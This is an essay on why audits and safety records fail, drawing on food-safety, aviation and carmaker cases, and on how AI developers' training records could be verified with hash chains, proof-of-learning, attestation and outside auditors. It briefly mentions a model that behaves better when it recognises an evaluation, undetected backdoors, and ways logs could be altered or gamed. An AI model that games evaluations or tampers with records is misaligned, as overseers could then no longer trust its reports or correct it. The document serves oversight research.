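On March 27, 2008, a private auditor from the American Institute of Baking rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, as "superior". The plant scored 910 points out of 1,000, according to Food Engineering. Within a year, investigators had traced one of the worst US food poisoning outbreaks in recent years to the company.

The New York Times' *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009) reconstructs the audit. Food companies such as Kellogg wanted it, but the peanut company paid for it and knew in advance when the auditor would come. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to *Salmonella*. He had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. When he asked for more time, the company agreed to pay for it, but only in future audits.

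The auditor confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products. He did not ask to see any *Salmonella* results, and AIB did not require him to test for the bacteria himself. The company's records showed *Salmonella* in its products as early as June 2007. AIB's president later told *Food Engineering* that seven tests came back positive in early 2008, and that the company shipped the product after a second round came back negative. A small sample can easily miss the bacteria, so the negative retest did not disprove the first results.

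A different firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, audited the plant that April and gave it 91 out of 100. Its auditor found nearly two dozen problems and rated them all minor. The insurer AIG paid for this audit and then, according to the peanut company's lawyers, sold the company recall insurance.

The company also falsified documents. Food manufacturers often ask for a certificate of analysis, which summarises laboratory results for a shipment. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Peanut Company President Gets 28 Years*, prosecutors at the later criminal trial presented evidence that executives had fabricated these certificates. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company Officials Sentenced to Prison* reports that the conspirators also shipped contaminated products before the test results had arrived. A Kellogg spokeswoman told Perishable Pundit that the company had received written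 results showing no *Salmonella* in its peanut paste. Kellogg therefore had a high audit score and clean test results for the same supplier, and neither was a reliable guide to conditions at the plant.

The CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) counts 714 people with the outbreak strain in 46 states. Nine died and 166 went to hospital, and companies recalled 3,918 products, according to HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak*. The plant's workers, who were best placed to notice the danger, also cited the audits when The New York Times asked why they hadn't pursued their own concerns.

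### Jensen Farms

The auditor of Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Granada, Colorado, correctly recorded the most important fact but still gave the farm a "superior" score. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) describes how this happened.

In August 2010 an auditor gave the farm's packing plant a score of 95%. At the time, the farm added chlorine to the water that cooled its melons. The owners said the auditor then told them that their cooling machine, which recirculated its water, could be a source of contamination, though he later said he could not remember whether he had given any advice. The farm replaced the machine with second-hand equipment built for potatoes and stopped using chlorine or any other antimicrobial in the water.

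A second auditor from the same subcontractor, working for the auditing company Primus Labs, visited on July 25, 2011. He spent about four hours at the plant and gave it 96%. He noted on the front page that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution, but he deducted nothing for it. Primus took points off only for breaches of Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance for cantaloupes. The subcontractor's president explained that "guidelines are opinions", while "regulations are law". The audit did list misplaced stickers on pest traps as a deficiency.

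On September 2, Colorado reported seven recent *Listeria* cases among people who had eaten cantaloupe. FDA inspectors arrived unannounced eight days later and found *Listeria* in 13 of 39 samples from the facility. They named the potato equipment and the untreated water as probable causes. By January 2012, 146 people in 28 states had fallen ill and 30 had died. Garry, writing about private audits, put the deaths at 32 by early February.

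The FDA also found that the building's design let water pool on the floor near the equipment. Marler notes in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* that the July auditor had given 10 points out of 10 for floors in good condition with no standing water. The design presumably had not changed in the two months between, though other conditions may have.

The farm's distributor had visited shortly before the audit, and its executive vice president said she concentrated on documents, particularly the formatting of shipment records. The distributor's managers could not recall any buyer asking a grower to fix something after a passing grade. This is decoupling without fraud, since everyone could read that the melons went through untreated water, but buyers cared only about the score.

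Primus passed 98.7% of its audits in 2010. A pass that common can't tell a buyer much unless dangerous plants are very rare. Suppose 5% of plants are dangerous, and assume in the auditors' favour that every plant that failed was one of them. The failures then account for 1.3 of the 5 percentage points, so 3.7/5, or 74%, of the dangerous plants passed:

likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass, if safe) / P(pass, if dangerous) = 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

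A passing audit would raise a buyer's confidence in a plant from 95% to about 96%. If only 1% of plants were dangerous, though, the same pass rate could come from an auditor who caught every one. The outbreaks show that a deadly plant can get a high score, but they are a handful of cases among the many thousands of audits such firms carry out each year.

Repeating the same kind of audit adds little evidence. The New York Times reported that the Westland/Hallmark Meat Company passed 17 audits in 2007. An undercover video made that year showed its workers using forklifts to force sick cows into the slaughterhouse. The 17 passes would be strong evidence only if each auditor had a separate chance of finding out what workers did when no auditor was there.

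### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had already produced a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

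The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* recounts how they missed the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the loss. The team had instead treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise to document a conclusion it already held.

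A document written this way has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however long it is, because the team would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous aircraft. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He said its symptoms included excessive length, obscure language, audits that looked only at process, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that engineers would look for danger first. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

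AI developers have adopted safety cases, and OpenAI's September guidelines rely on them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that the way AI researchers use them could lead to paper safety. In aerospace, engineers begin the safety case during design and keep revising it until the aircraft retires, so the argument rests on decisions they made to reduce particular hazards. In much of the AI literature, the safety case instead begins when a model is ready for release, and the argument is that the model is safe because testers could not find a serious problem. By then the developer has spent the money and wants to launch, so it is a bad time to discover that the model is unsafe.

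Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers test their models rigorously and do not set out to confirm a foregone conclusion. OpenAI's guidelines also call for the safety case before a training run, which is earlier than in the approach Feakins and colleagues criticise. But the Nimrod team had years before the accident, and that time did not help because nobody seriously expected to find a fatal flaw.

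### A false value in a complete record

Carmakers rely on a long chain of certificates, test reports and approvals from their suppliers. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) collects 13 cases made public between 2012 and 2024 in which this evidence failed, and sorts them by what went wrong. The table's right-hand column gives an invented AI counterpart for each.

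| What went wrong | Cases | Example | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody invented or altered a result | 4 | Takata gave carmakers false test reports that hid ruptures in its airbag inflators | Staff enter a passing score for an evaluation they never ran |
| Staff obtained a real result by a method the rules did not prescribe | 5 | Suzuki measured components instead of running the required coasting test | Staff evaluate a model with different settings from those in company policy |
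| Somebody without authority approved the product | 2 | Uncertified inspectors signed off Nissan cars | An employee with no authority to do so approves a release |
| A supplier's false certificate entered its customers' records | 1 | Kobe Steel rewrote inspection data for metal it sold to about 500 customers | A data supplier wrongly certifies that it removed test questions |
| The product behaved differently under test | 1 | Volkswagen's software ran full emissions controls only during official tests | A model recognises an evaluation and behaves better than it does in use |

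An invented result is especially hard to spot from documents. Suppose a test report needs a date, a machine number, a measured strength of at least 8.0 and a signature. The part measures 7.4, but the engineer writes 9.1. Every field is full and the value is in range, so a reviewer or a program that looks for missing steps will accept the report. Deka and Sarkar call such a record "conformant by construction". If the engineer had written 7.4, the same check would have stopped the part. The check therefore catches a failed part only when staff report the result honestly, which gives people under pressure a reason to change the number.

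An outside panel found 174 irregularities across 64 Daihatsu models, some dating back to 1989, and blamed pressure from rigid schedules and the expectation that cars would pass the first time. Breaking a procedure does not always make a product less safe. Toyota submitted pedestrian-protection data from tests at an impact angle of 65 degrees instead of the required 50, and said its tests were harsher than the rule required.

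Routine document checks, such as customers' approval of test packages or audits of a supplier's quality system, exposed none of the 13 failures. Companies reported seven themselves, some only after the government had ordered a review. Regulators uncovered two, and customers or other outsiders uncovered another two. One emerged after an accident and one through an internal investigation.

These cases show that false records can survive routine checks for years, but they don't show how often the checks fail, because Deka and Sarkar could find only failures that had become public. When a customer rejects a false certificate on arrival, the case rarely makes the news, so a list like theirs would contain few successes even if routine checks worked well. Deka and Sarkar also work for a company that develops compliance software, which gives them an interest in the conclusion.

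### Documents about AI models

Kroll and colleagues apply the same ideas to the documents that AI developers write about their datasets and models. They regard the assumption that these documents help people notice and reduce risks, which supporters make, as an empirical question that researchers still need to study where people actually use the documents. They expect a document to help only if staff work with it when they set requirements, choose a design, decide on a release and investigate incidents, and to change nothing if somebody writes it afterwards to satisfy a requirement.

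Extensive documentation can even do harm. Kroll and colleagues describe a company whose leaders routinely release products that have failed a voluntary bias or security test. If the company also has a long list of passing results from other tests, an outsider may struggle to see that the one failure mattered and that nobody acted on it. Kroll and colleagues trace part of the problem to organisations where safety reviewers have no veto and managers reward releases.

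One proposed remedy is traceability, meaning that an investigator can follow a system's behaviour back to the decisions that produced it. Software teams already have part of this, because their tools automatically save every version of the code, but the reasons for a change often survive only in scattered notes. To support the claim that no grader read a model's reasoning, a traceable record would link the grader's code to the person who approved it, the rule they applied and the training run that used it.

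*Unsafe at any AUC* draws most of its evidence from disasters such as Chernobyl, the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These make it plausible that AI documents could become rituals, but they do not show whether that has happened. Transparency scores, such as those in Stanford's index of AI developers, count what a developer discloses, so they do not show this either. A developer can raise its score by writing more without changing how it trains or tests a model. A low score does show that outsiders lack information, but a high score does not establish that the disclosed information is true.

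An examiner could measure decoupling directly by comparing a sample of 100 factual statements from system cards, such as "we removed test questions from the training data", with the code and logs from the runs they describe. The share of statements that the code and logs confirmed would measure the cards' quality. Outsiders can't do this without access to material that developers normally keep private.

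### The reply: look at better records

Defenders of record-keeping answer that the fault in these scandals lay with shallow audits, not with records. The Peanut Corporation's own laboratory results showed the contamination, and the auditor could have asked for them. At Jensen Farms, the decisive fact appeared on the first page of the audit. Better examiners could also find problems. Nestlé inspected Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from the company, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*. Costco, Kraft Foods and the restaurant company Darden added their own inspections and tests to private audits.

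Records also helped convict people who had falsified other records. The Gold Sheet's *Quality Cover-ups Lead to Lengthy Prison Terms in Salmonella Case* reports that internal e-mails showed Peanut Corporation officials had faked certificates. In September 2015 a judge sentenced the company's former owner, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison, then the harshest punishment for a producer in a food poisoning case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-peanut company exec gets 28 years in salmonella outbreak that killed 9* (2015).

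This reply refutes the claim that records are worthless, but it understates what went wrong. The food auditors walked through the plants as well as reading documents, and state inspectors who visited the Peanut Corporation also found only minor problems. A visit achieves little if the auditor has only a few hours, lacks the relevant expertise or can't deduct points for the main hazard. How audits are paid for also matters. Some cost as little as $1,000, compared with the $8,000 the FDA spent on inspecting a plant, and the plant often chose and paid the auditor. A later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, found that changing such arrangements made their reports more truthful.

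The prison sentences came more than six years after the outbreak, so the records helped punish those responsible but did not prevent the deaths. Prosecution also requires a crime, so it would not have stopped the Nimrod team, who believed their own conclusion, or an auditor who followed his company's scoring rules.

The e-mails and laboratory results were better evidence than the certificates because staff produced them to run the business, not to satisfy a customer. An AI developer's equivalents would be its code history, internal messages and raw logs, and an outsider should generally trust these more than a document written for publication. That advantage may shrink once staff expect outsiders to read these records. An engineer who knows a regulator will see a message can phone a colleague instead, and a team that controls its own logs can delete or edit an awkward entry before anyone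 asks for it.

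## The case for tamper-evident records tied to the computation

Engineers can make it much harder for a developer to edit its own logs unnoticed by building a log in which any later change is visible and checking parts of it by re-running the computation it describes. A developer making a false claim would then struggle to produce a record that passes these checks, so a record that passes has a higher likelihood ratio.

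### What an audit trail contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) designs such a log and illustrates it with two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer's income. Months go by before a loan officer passes on the complaint. The bank needs to know which version of the model was answering at the time, what instructions and settings it ran with, who approved it, and whether anyone made an emergency fix. Many companies keep those facts in separate experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads.

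The other case involves a clinic whose AI assistant drafts notes after visits. Reviewers notice delays in following up abnormal test results, often after visits where the doctor had used the assistant. A vendor trained the model and a health system installed it, so neither has the full history. Investigators would also want to know how often doctors accepted a draft with few changes.

The audit trail that would answer these questions runs from the choice of data to the handling of incidents:

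| Stage | What the trail records | Who or what writes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Source, licence, filtering and version of each dataset | Data software; the person who approves its use |
| Training | Code version, settings, dataset version, saved checkpoints | Training software |
| Evaluation | Model version, tests, scores and known limits | Evaluation software |
| Release decision | Approved version, permitted uses, any exception to a rule | The person who authorises the release |
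| Deployment | Version, instructions, tools, safeguards, and which users have access | Deployment software |
| Incident | When someone noticed the problem, who assessed it, what they decided and why | Monitoring software and incident staff |

Every entry has its own identifier and records the time, the system, the person or program responsible and the type of event. It also includes identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment, so an investigator can list everything that happened to one model in chronological order. A free field holds the details, and two codes link the entry to the one before it. When a person approves something, the entry includes the reason and any conditions. An organisation can also set rules for the trail, for example that a deployment entry is valid only if an earlier approval covers it.

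Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source version that plugs into common training software with a few lines of code. Its training entries cover events such as the start of a run, a saved checkpoint or a finished evaluation. To show whether a grader read a model's reasoning, the trail would also need an entry for every scored attempt, including the exact text the grader received. The storage looks manageable, since a run with ten million attempts and 30 kilobytes of grader input per attempt would produce 300 gigabytes of text, which fits on one hard drive.

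The trail could be kept in the developer's own database, set to prevent overwriting, or in a ledger run by a neutral party. The neutral ledger is better evidence because neither the developer's staff nor an AI agent with access to the developer's servers could quietly change it. Developers are unlikely to hand their raw logs to anyone, though. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation publish only a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details, such as the model's version. The clinic's trail could then point to the vendor's evaluation without containing it.

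The open-source version shows that such logging takes little effort, but not that it changes anyone's behavior. Ojewale and colleagues call for field experiments to test that.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function is the usual way to compute a file's fingerprint. The most common one, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a file of any length. The same file always produces the same code, changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. An outsider who holds a file's code can therefore tell later whether the file has changed, even if they never had a copy of the original.

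In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from both the entry and the code before it:

code of entry n = hash(text of entry n, code of entry n − 1)

Suppose a log has three entries, and an employee later changes the second to read "0 attempts". The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original code | Code recomputed after the change |
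|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grader version 7 approved | 4c1a | 4c1a |
| 2 | Grader received reasoning text in 10,000 attempts | 9be2 | d703 |
| 3 | Checkpoint 40 approved for release | 61f8 | a25e |

If the employee changes only the text, a program that replays the chain finds that the second entry no longer matches its code, 9be2. Replacing that code with d703 moves the mismatch to the third entry, whose code depended on 9be2. The employee would also have to recompute every later code, and the log would then end in a25e instead of 61f8.

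A chain that never leaves the developer's servers gives little protection. Someone with full access could cut off the last few entries, or rewrite the whole log and recompute its codes, and the chain would still replay correctly. An ordinary computer can recompute a million such codes in seconds. An outsider who noted down 61f8 before the change could detect it.

### Merkle trees and outside time-stamps

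To check one entry in a chain of a million, an auditor would have to replay a large part of it. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same to the results until a single code, the root, is left. With four entries, the calculation is:

- A = hash(entry 1, entry 2)
- B = hash(entry 3, entry 4)
- root = hash(A, B)

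In a log of four entries, A is the hash of the first two entries' hashes combined, B is the same for the last two, and the root is the hash of A and B combined. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the developer shows the entry, the hash of entry 4, and A. The auditor recomputes B and then the root, and compares the result with the root the developer handed over earlier. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes.

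An auditor who sees one entry in a record of a million learns nothing about the other 999,999. This helps a developer keep its training data private, but the auditor has to choose the entry, because otherwise the developer will show a harmless one.

An outside time-stamp lets anyone confirm later that a log existed in its present form by a given date. The developer can send the root to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the time, or the developer can publish the root on a ledger that many parties keep copies of. Staff can still change entries before the stamp. If an evaluation goes badly on Tuesday and the developer stamps its log on Friday, staff have three days to alter the recorded result. A developer could also keep two versions of a log, stamp both and show the more favorable one. A public ledger with exactly one log per training run would prevent this, provided the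 developer registers the run before it starts.

### Linking the evaluated model to the deployed one

The same model fingerprint should appear in an audit trail's evaluation, approval and deployment entries. It should cover the model's weights, instructions, safeguards and tools, so that connecting the model to a payment system, for example, would change the fingerprint.

Any change to a model's weights changes its fingerprint. For example, developers often convert weights to a less precise number format to make the model cheaper to run. This may barely affect the model's behaviour, but the new fingerprint is unrelated to the old one. The developer then has to either evaluate the converted model or record the conversion and give evidence that the earlier results still apply.

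Customers who use a model over the internet cannot compute its fingerprint, so they rely on the developer's software to report the right one. They could instead check the model's answers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service in which everyone who runs or checks a model uses the same type of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI computation, and the same software versions. Repeating a request should then give the same answer, bit for bit. A different answer suggests another model, other settings or a fault.

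### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects an entry only after someone writes it. If an engineer records 9.1 for a car part that measured 7.4, the chain preserves the 9.1.

Checking the chain also cannot reveal events that were never logged, and numbering the entries exposes only deletions. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing the log with a record the developer needs for another purpose, such as its bill for computing time. If the bill covers 10,000 processors for a month and the log accounts for only 8,000, the developer needs to explain the difference.

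Re-running parts of the training is a better cross-check, because if the data or settings were misreported, the re-run should not reproduce the recorded weights.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a verification method on this fact. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, together with the settings, a list of the data behind each step and hashes of that data. It signs the records and encrypts them so that only the verifier can read them. The verifier then works through these steps:

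1. Confirm the signature and decrypt the records.
2. Test whether the starting weights look like a fresh random draw. If training started from an existing model, ask for the proof that covers that model.
3. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and pick out the largest moves in each epoch, which is one full pass through the data.
4. Compare the data for those intervals with the hashes, and re-run the training from the recorded starting point.
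5. Accept an interval if the result falls within a set distance of the recorded weights.

The test of the starting weights helps expose an undeclared earlier stage of training. In experiments on two small image models, one failed the test after an average of seven training steps and the other after a single step.

A verifier has to accept re-run weights that fall within a set distance of the recorded ones, because re-running never reproduces the weights exactly. Jia and colleagues trained each model for 200 epochs of 390 steps and measured the error as a share of the distance between two models trained separately from scratch. For the smaller model, repeating one step gave an error of 0.001. Repeating the entire run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave an error of 0.955, so the copy was nearly as far from the original as a separately trained model. Tiny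 differences caused by the hardware had grown over 78,000 steps. A verifier therefore has to restart from recorded checkpoints and re-run only short stretches. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already do, was enough to keep the error well below that of a full re-run.

The compute needed for checking depends on how many stretches of training the verifier re-runs. Re-running 39 of the 390 steps in each epoch takes about a tenth of the compute used in the original training. The verifier will reject honest developers whose hardware differs if the distance allowed between the re-run and recorded results is too small, and may accept false records if it is too large.

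Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that some early proofs of this kind could be forged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both robustness against cheating and use at large scale as unsolved. Jia and colleagues also had in mind a cheat who claims to have trained a model but wants to avoid the expense. A developer that wants to hide part of its training is harder to catch because it has already paid for the run.

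### Testing for the claimed training data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal for their proof-of-training-data, which should stop even a developer with plenty of computing power from passing off a false dataset as the real one. They compute the starting weights and the order of the data in advance from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later changes a single item, the hash produces a different order, and the saved checkpoints no longer match it.

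To see whether the checkpoints do fit, the verifier uses the brief overfitting that follows training on an item. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a low loss means good prediction. For each sampled item, the verifier computes:

memorisation = average loss on texts kept out of training − loss on this item

If the average loss is 3.2 and the item's loss is 3.0, memorisation is 0.2. Memorisation should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the item and then fade. The verifier has reason to re-run a segment if the claimed data show no jump at the claimed point, or if the changes in the weights are large or irregular.

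Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They also used public checkpoints from models with up to a billion weights, and the jump was clearer in the larger ones. The new tests need only about 1% of the data and 1.3% of the computation used in the original training, not counting any re-running. The tests could detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment.

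Secretly added data is a bigger problem, because the verifier doesn't know which items to test for. When Choi and colleagues added computer code equal to 5% of one segment, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights had moved unusually far, and re-running the segment confirmed the addition. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both tests, so the method cannot yet rule out a planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Choi and colleagues present the method as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved it secure.

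### Why identical computations give different answers

Verifiers could do without a tolerance, and leave less room for cheating, if re-running gave identical weights. The obstacle is rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited count of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example whose correct answer is 0.002:

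65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

When a chip adds a small number to 65,504 and has too few digits to store the result, the small number disappears. For the same calculation, NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0.

Srivastava and colleagues solve this by having the developer train at higher precision than it needs and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The developer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. On three types of NVIDIA chip, this gave exactly the same weights for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. But the developer has to change how it trains and has to store many rounding decisions.

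Badash and colleagues leave the training unchanged and simulate the chip instead. They multiplied carefully chosen numbers to work out the order in which NVIDIA's chips add. Chips of the A100's generation add the running total to the first eight products and then add the other eight, while the next generation adds all sixteen at once. The simulator runs on an ordinary processor and exactly matched all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. An auditor needs to know only which chip the developer used.

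*EigenAI*, by contrast, attributes differences between chip generations mainly to software scheduling. The two results are compatible for *EigenAI*'s own service, which allows only one type of chip. But if different chips add numbers in different orders, as *Hawkeye* found, an auditor whose chips differ from the developer's can't reproduce the developer's results exactly by controlling the software alone. The simulator is a promising component of an audit, but it doesn't yet cover whole models, and it runs on an ordinary processor, which is much slower than a GPU.

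### Re-running a random sample

Recent proposals have the developer commit to its checkpoints before anyone decides which ones to check. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist divides a training run into segments and saves each one's starting state, data and final weights. After every epoch, the scientist publishes the Merkle root of these records. A random number that nobody could predict, such as the next code on a public blockchain, then determines which segments to check. The scientist keeps the records for those segments and deletes the rest, which saves storage. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes per checkpoint, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill 200 terabytes even before the additional data needed to resume training.

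A verifier can check a training run by re-running a random sample of its segments. Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and cost $100 million in computing. Re-running 60 of them would cost about $6 million. If the records of 50 segments are false, the verifier has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 6%.

Re-running random segments of training is a good way to expose a largely invented history, but it can easily miss a violation that lasted one day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that running tests that need little computation on every training segment is a more workable safeguard against rare violations, citing work by Choi and colleagues. *OVIG* (2026) adds a financial incentive for companies that train models for customers. A committee replays random intervals of the training, and the company gets paid only if all of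 them pass.

Srivastava and colleagues describe a procedure for an auditor who can repeat the entire run. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they follow the mismatched branches down to the first checkpoint where their results differ. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge can then see who is right by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. A developer that refuses to share part of its tree fails the audit. The procedure relies on the exact reproduction described above, because without it two honest parties would get different results from the start.

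### Signed statements from chips

Hardware attestation relies on a signed record from the chip instead of re-running the computation. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. The chip computes a hash of the program it is running and signs the hash with that key. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's list of public keys. Suppose an examiner reads the training code and confirms that it removes the model's reasoning before calling the grader. Attestation could then show that this exact code ran on the developer's machines.

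A signature covers only the chip that made it, so the developer could do undeclared training on other chips. An outsider who relies on the signature has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. Srivastava and colleagues note that attestation requires a protected mode that slows training, and that extracting the key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a lighter version, in which chips occasionally save and sign a hash of the part of the weights in their memory. A verifier could then test whether the declared training history leads to those weights. The paper rates the feasibility as medium and estimates a wait of one to five years, though it expects that trying this with existing chips would be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would use the protected mode only for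 occasional tests on a small fraction of the hardware, which limits the slowdown.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation on secret data gave a particular result, without revealing the data. Such a proof could in principle cover a full training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because the proof has to cover the weight adjustments, the software's running record of earlier adjustments and the random choice of data.

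*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, and each of those steps probably required far more computation than the image model's. The paper describes proof of full training as too computationally demanding to be practical for language models, and instead proves a model's test score. The developer commits to its weights with a code that works like a fingerprint. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. Because the weights are fixed before the auditor picks the questions, the developer cannot train on those questions.

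Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The benchmarks covered only the main operations, on texts of 512 tokens, so a complete audit could take longer. The proofs use a version of the weights converted to whole numbers, which a developer would still have to link to the version its customers use.

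The proof gives an outsider excellent evidence of how the committed model scores. It doesn't show whether a grader read the model's reasoning during training, because it covers only the finished weights.

### Checking a reinforcement learning run

The claim about graders concerns reinforcement learning, where these methods are weakest. Proof-of-training-data does not apply there, because the model produces its own training data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data beforehand. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* also identifies reinforcement learning with a learned grader as especially difficult to replicate.

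A developer could still make its grader log checkable by combining some of these tools. During training, it would hash every grader input and score, and time-stamp the root hash every hour. After the run, an auditor would search all the inputs for reasoning text, re-run the grader on a random sample to check whether the scores match, and re-run a few training updates to check whether those scores lead to the recorded weights.

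The second check tests whether the log contains what the grader received. If the grader saw reasoning that the log omits, and that reasoning changed its score, the recorded score should differ from the one the auditor gets by rerunning the grader on the logged input. If the reasoning did not change the score, the auditor would find nothing, but the exposure would not have affected the weights either. The check works only if the grader gives repeatable answers. A grader that is itself a language model would have to run on the same kind of chip with the same random draws, as in *EigenAI*'s service.

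A small random sample of the whole run could easily miss a single badly configured task, so the auditor should sample attempts from every task. If the run has 500 tasks, the auditor can draw five attempts from each, which means re-running the grader only 2,500 times and is certain to cover the faulty task. This assumes that the log lists every task, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large commercial model.

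### Secrecy and scale

Most of these checks require a verifier to see data, weights or code that developers guard closely. Even a small sample can expose a lot. In proof-of-learning, if a verifier re-runs four of the 390 steps in each of 200 epochs, about 1% of the training, the expected share of the dataset it sees is:

1 − (1 − 4/390)^200 ≈ 87%

The share is so high because the model trains on every item 200 times. For a language model that trains on its data only once, re-running 1% of the steps exposes about 1% of the data.

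*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* would rely on verifiers legally bound to secrecy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a sealed cluster of computers that both the developer and the verifier have inspected. The verifier holds only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer loads the originals onto the cluster, which checks them against the hashes and runs the verifier's tests. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, so the developer doesn't have to hand over its data. Both sides must trust the machines, though, and that trust may be harder to arrange than the cryptography.

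Hash chains, time-stamps and fingerprints use standard software, and a developer could introduce them now for very little money. Re-running samples is much harder and more expensive. It is technically plausible for a developer that cooperates, but the published training experiments described here used models with at most about a billion weights. Large runs also spread each calculation over thousands of chips, and Badash and colleagues name distributed training as a remaining challenge for exact reproduction. An outsider should therefore hold the lack of any time-stamped log against a developer much more than the lack of a full replay, which few developers could provide.

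## The case for outside examiners who can question the record

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider check whether anyone has changed an entry. It doesn't help them decide which entries to read, and it leaves out anything staff know but never wrote down. Supporters of outside examination argue that a record becomes good evidence only once someone independent of the developer can choose what to look at, interview the people involved and test the model.

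Suppose a training run has 500 tasks, and five of them wrongly sent the model's reasoning to the grader. If the developer knows which five and picks 20 tasks to show, the sample will be clean. A clean sample would be just as likely if no grader had read any reasoning, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If an examiner draws the 20 tasks at random, the chance of missing all five is about 81%, and a clean sample has a ratio of about 1.2. With 200 tasks, the chance of missing all five falls to 8% and the ratio rises to 13. An examiner therefore needs both the right to choose the tasks and the time to read many of them. Interviews can save some of that time, because an engineer who remembers the five tasks can name them.

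### Four levels of audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use private information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because developers have good reasons to keep some details secret and interpreting the rest often takes an expert. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including models that only its employees use, since tests of one product can miss risks elsewhere.

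Audits range from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The API in the first row is an interface that software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they assume about deception | Readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an API, with its chain of thought; a few internal documents; attestations about training | The company's statements are largely true | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
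| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, past incidents, staff from several teams | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the parts they sample are representative | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
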